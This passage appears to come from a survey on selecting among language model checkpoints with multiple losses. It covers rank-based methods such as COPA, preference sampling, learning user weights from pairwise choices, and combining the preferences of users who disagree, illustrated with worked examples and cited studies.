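| COPA | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 (top 17%) | 0.60 kg (top 18%) |

The two sums selected models at opposite extremes, and COPA selected a compromise. The analytic hierarchy process, a method from the 1970s, arguably found a better compromise, a model that scored 5.6 points higher than COPA's with only 3% more carbon dioxide emissions. COPA missed it because ranks don't reflect the size of the differences between models. Javaloy and colleagues still prefer COPA, mainly because the older method reached only a few models on the front as they varied the weights. They also warn users to check the original values before deciding.

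A model's rank depends on which other models are in the pool. Among the four checkpoints, COPA with equal weights and p = ∞ picks B, which is second on both losses. Suppose the team adds four slightly worse versions of C, with first losses between 0.61 and 0.64 and second losses between 0.21 and 0.24. None of them is worth choosing, since C is better on both losses. But they all beat B on the second loss, so B falls to sixth there and COPA switches to C.

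Javaloy and colleagues treat the pool as a random sample from a wider population of models. Under that assumption, the percentile rank of a model near the middle has a standard deviation of √(0.25/N) for a pool of N models, which is about 1 percentage point for 2,148 models and 18 points for eight. But a large pool does not solve the problem of copies, because public leaderboards contain many variants of the same few base models.

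Preference sampling has a similar weakness, which voting theorists call vote splitting. If the team adds a checkpoint close to A, with losses of 0.22 and 0.57, then C wins 49% of the draws, A wins 40% and the new checkpoint wins 11%. C is chosen, although A and the similar checkpoint together win 51%. The paper on preference sampling suggests that GPT-3.5 may have taken wins from GPT-4 in this way on DecodingTrust.

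### Learning weights from pairwise choices

Instead of guessing the weights, a team can infer them from people's choices. The usual model is the one behind Chatbot Arena's ratings, with a weighted sum in place of the rating:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[S_w(y) − S_w(x)] / τ)),

where S is a loss and τ measures how random the person's choices are. The program starts with a range of plausible weightings, asks a question, and shifts belief towards the weightings that predicted the answer.

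Suppose a user's w is either 0.25 or 0.75, both are equally likely, and τ is 0.1. If the user picks A over C, the probability that w is 0.75 rises from 50% to 88%, and a second such answer raises it to 98%. Comparing B with D would reveal almost nothing about w, because the user would slightly prefer B at either value. A well-designed program therefore asks the user to compare A and C.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) choose questions on this principle in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Their program looks for the pair of answers whose predicted result is most uncertain, given the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. The program also learns the measures themselves, a small set of scoring functions, from many users' choices, so it only has to find the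 weights for each new user.

In a test of the method, 28 volunteers each made 15 choices from which the program learned, then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalised version. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some of that gain may have come from changes that nearly everyone liked, such as more detail, rather than from personalisation. Showing volunteers answers personalised for somebody else would have separated the two effects.

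In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate a user's weights from their choices, then use those weights to average 16 to 29 copies of a small model, each trained on a different reward, as in rewarded soups. After 100 choices per user, the weighted average beat an equal mixture in 91.7% of decided comparisons on summarising X-ray reports, 77.1% on captioning images and 64.3% on writing stories. Gains appeared after as few as ten choices.

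AI judges played almost all of these users, and one of the researchers did the only human check. Ten choices also give little information about so many weights. In simulations, the program's stated uncertainty after 10 or 25 choices was accurate but about as wide as before any choices. Fine-tuning a separate model on each user's 100 choices usually worked better, though it takes much more compute. The averaged model won only 38%, 8% and 36% of decided comparisons against these separate models on the three tasks. As with rewarded soups, even perfectly estimated weights may not give the intended trade-off.

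A team can also ask the user to compare whole Pareto fronts. *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that shows the user pairs of fronts, plotted by accuracy and energy use. The user chooses between fronts 28 times, covering every pair among eight fronts. The program learns from these choices how to score a front, then searches for training settings that produce a high-scoring one. It did at least as well as optimising a standard formula such as hypervolume in 11 of 16 comparisons.

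The benefit was largest when the standard formula was wrong for the user. For users who wanted a wide spread of models, optimising the learned score reached a spread of 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the correct formula and 0.19 for a formula that measures even spacing. The users were again simulated, and each followed one of the formulas exactly. Giovanelli and colleagues consider the method practical only for two losses, because people would struggle to compare fronts in more dimensions. The user still has to pick a model from the final front.

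### Beyond weighted sums and pairs

Two answers are enough to show that a person's preferences do not follow a weighted sum. Preferring B to A implies a w below 0.41, and preferring B to C implies a w above 0.58. A program that assumes a weighted sum has to treat one of these answers as a mistake. It would settle on a w near 0.5 and recommend A or C, the two models this person just rejected.

Bayesian optimisation with preference feedback can avoid this error because it doesn't have to assume a weighted sum. It fits a flexible curve to how much the user likes each option, estimates how uncertain the curve is at each point, and then proposes options that are either promising or poorly understood. This flexibility means the user has to answer more questions. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reduces that burden by letting people pick several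 favourites from a larger set. Choosing two images out of eight, for example, gives 12 pairwise preferences at once. *LILO* (2025) lets people describe what they want in words, and found that one message could be more useful than 8 to 16 pairwise choices, especially early in the search.

Most of these methods still assume that people are consistent. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) list nine methods. Only one allows for ties, and none allows for a user who has no preference yet. The usual methods treat a reversed choice as noise, although the person may have changed their mind after seeing more options. Ou and colleagues tested six ways of asking people for their preferences, with 360 participants, on text summaries and image colours. They recommend letting users rank several options and show how far apart those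 options are.

People can also state limits directly. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets users set a target and a strict limit for each measure. The program shows a few options from the front, the user moves one target or limit, and the program searches again.

Twenty-one online workers used this method and three others to find magazine covers with a requested balance of realism and vivid colour. By the second round, this method had brought them closer to the requested balance than pairwise choices had (p = 0.05). They also trusted it more, but rated its mental effort at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for pairwise choices. Because the researchers set the goal, the study tested how well people could reach a known target, which is easier than discovering what they want.

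In a harder test from the same paper, one expert planned radiotherapy for three past patients, with 30 minutes per plan. The program had to balance the dose to the tumour against the dose to five healthy areas. On a score where 1 roughly matches the plan doctors had approved, plans made with limits got 1.11 and plans made with pairwise choices got 0.80. For one patient, the plan made with limits covered 96.0% of the tumour with a bladder dose of 436 centigrays, better on both than the approved plan (95.6% and 458). The plan made with pairwise choices covered 89.0% with a bladder dose of 556. One expert is weak evidence about experts in general, but the result makes sense because a doctor who already knows the safe bladder dose can state it in one step.

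### Users who disagree

If users weight the losses differently, a team that must release a single model needs a rule for combining their weights. Suppose 55% of users put a weight of 0.7 on factual errors and 45% put 0.1 on them. The table gives each group's weighted loss.

| Checkpoint | Majority | Minority | Average over all users | Worse-off group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.320 | 0.560 | 0.428 | 0.560 |
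| B | 0.429 | 0.447 | 0.437 | 0.447 |
| C | 0.480 | 0.240 | 0.372 | 0.480 |

Voting for a favourite model selects A, because the majority likes it best. Minimizing the average loss selects C, because the minority gains more from C than the majority loses. Protecting the worse-off group selects B, even though nobody likes it best.

Preference sampling works like the vote if each draw represents a user. It doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so a slight majority preference can outweigh a minority's serious loss. Minimising the average loss does account for strength, but it requires comparing one person's loss with another's, and pairwise choices alone don't provide a basis for that comparison. For weighted-sum users, the average loss also depends only on their average weight, which is 0.43 here. The team would make the same choice if everyone had that weight, and no mix of such users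 would lead it to choose B.

Giving each group its own favourite model would lower the average loss to 0.284, 24% below that of the best single model. Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar benefit with simulated users. After fewer than ten answers from a new user, individual weights predicted that user's choices 10% to 15% better than a single reward model trained on all users. Training a completely separate reward model for each user worked poorly, and needed about 25 times as much data to match the individual weights.

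### What the rules assume about the scores

All the rules for choosing from published scores assume that a better score means a better model. On DecodingTrust, Llama 2, Falcon, MPT and RedPajama all scored 100 on fairness, and GPT-4 scored 63.7. A model that gives everyone the same answer treats all groups equally even if the answer is useless, so a perfect score may partly reflect a lack of ability. Falcon, MPT and RedPajama can win only when fairness has a large weight. If their fairness scores are misleading, the dismissal of these models in the paper on preference sampling may be correct, though for a different reason.

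The rules also assume that the scores cover everything users care about. Users like D best, but random weightings, worst loss, regret and COPA all rank B above D because they use only the scores.

Learning from choices could reveal this, because people see the answers and not just the scores. But with positive weights on the two losses, the program never gives D more than a 50% chance of beating B, so it treats each vote for D as noise. It also has little reason to ask users to compare B with D, since their choice would reveal almost nothing about w. If a team set aside a few questions for random pairs and users chose D over B ten times out of ten, the program would give that result a probability of less than one in 1,000, and the team would know that a measure was missing.

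A user can compare candidates directly, without using the scores. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) does this for single answers, chosen from a pool of 20 texts or 40 images. The program repeatedly asks the user to compare the current favourite with a challenger. D could win if users compared models this way, but each comparison would need many prompts, because a model's answers vary in quality and only some requests are ambiguous enough for D's questions to help.
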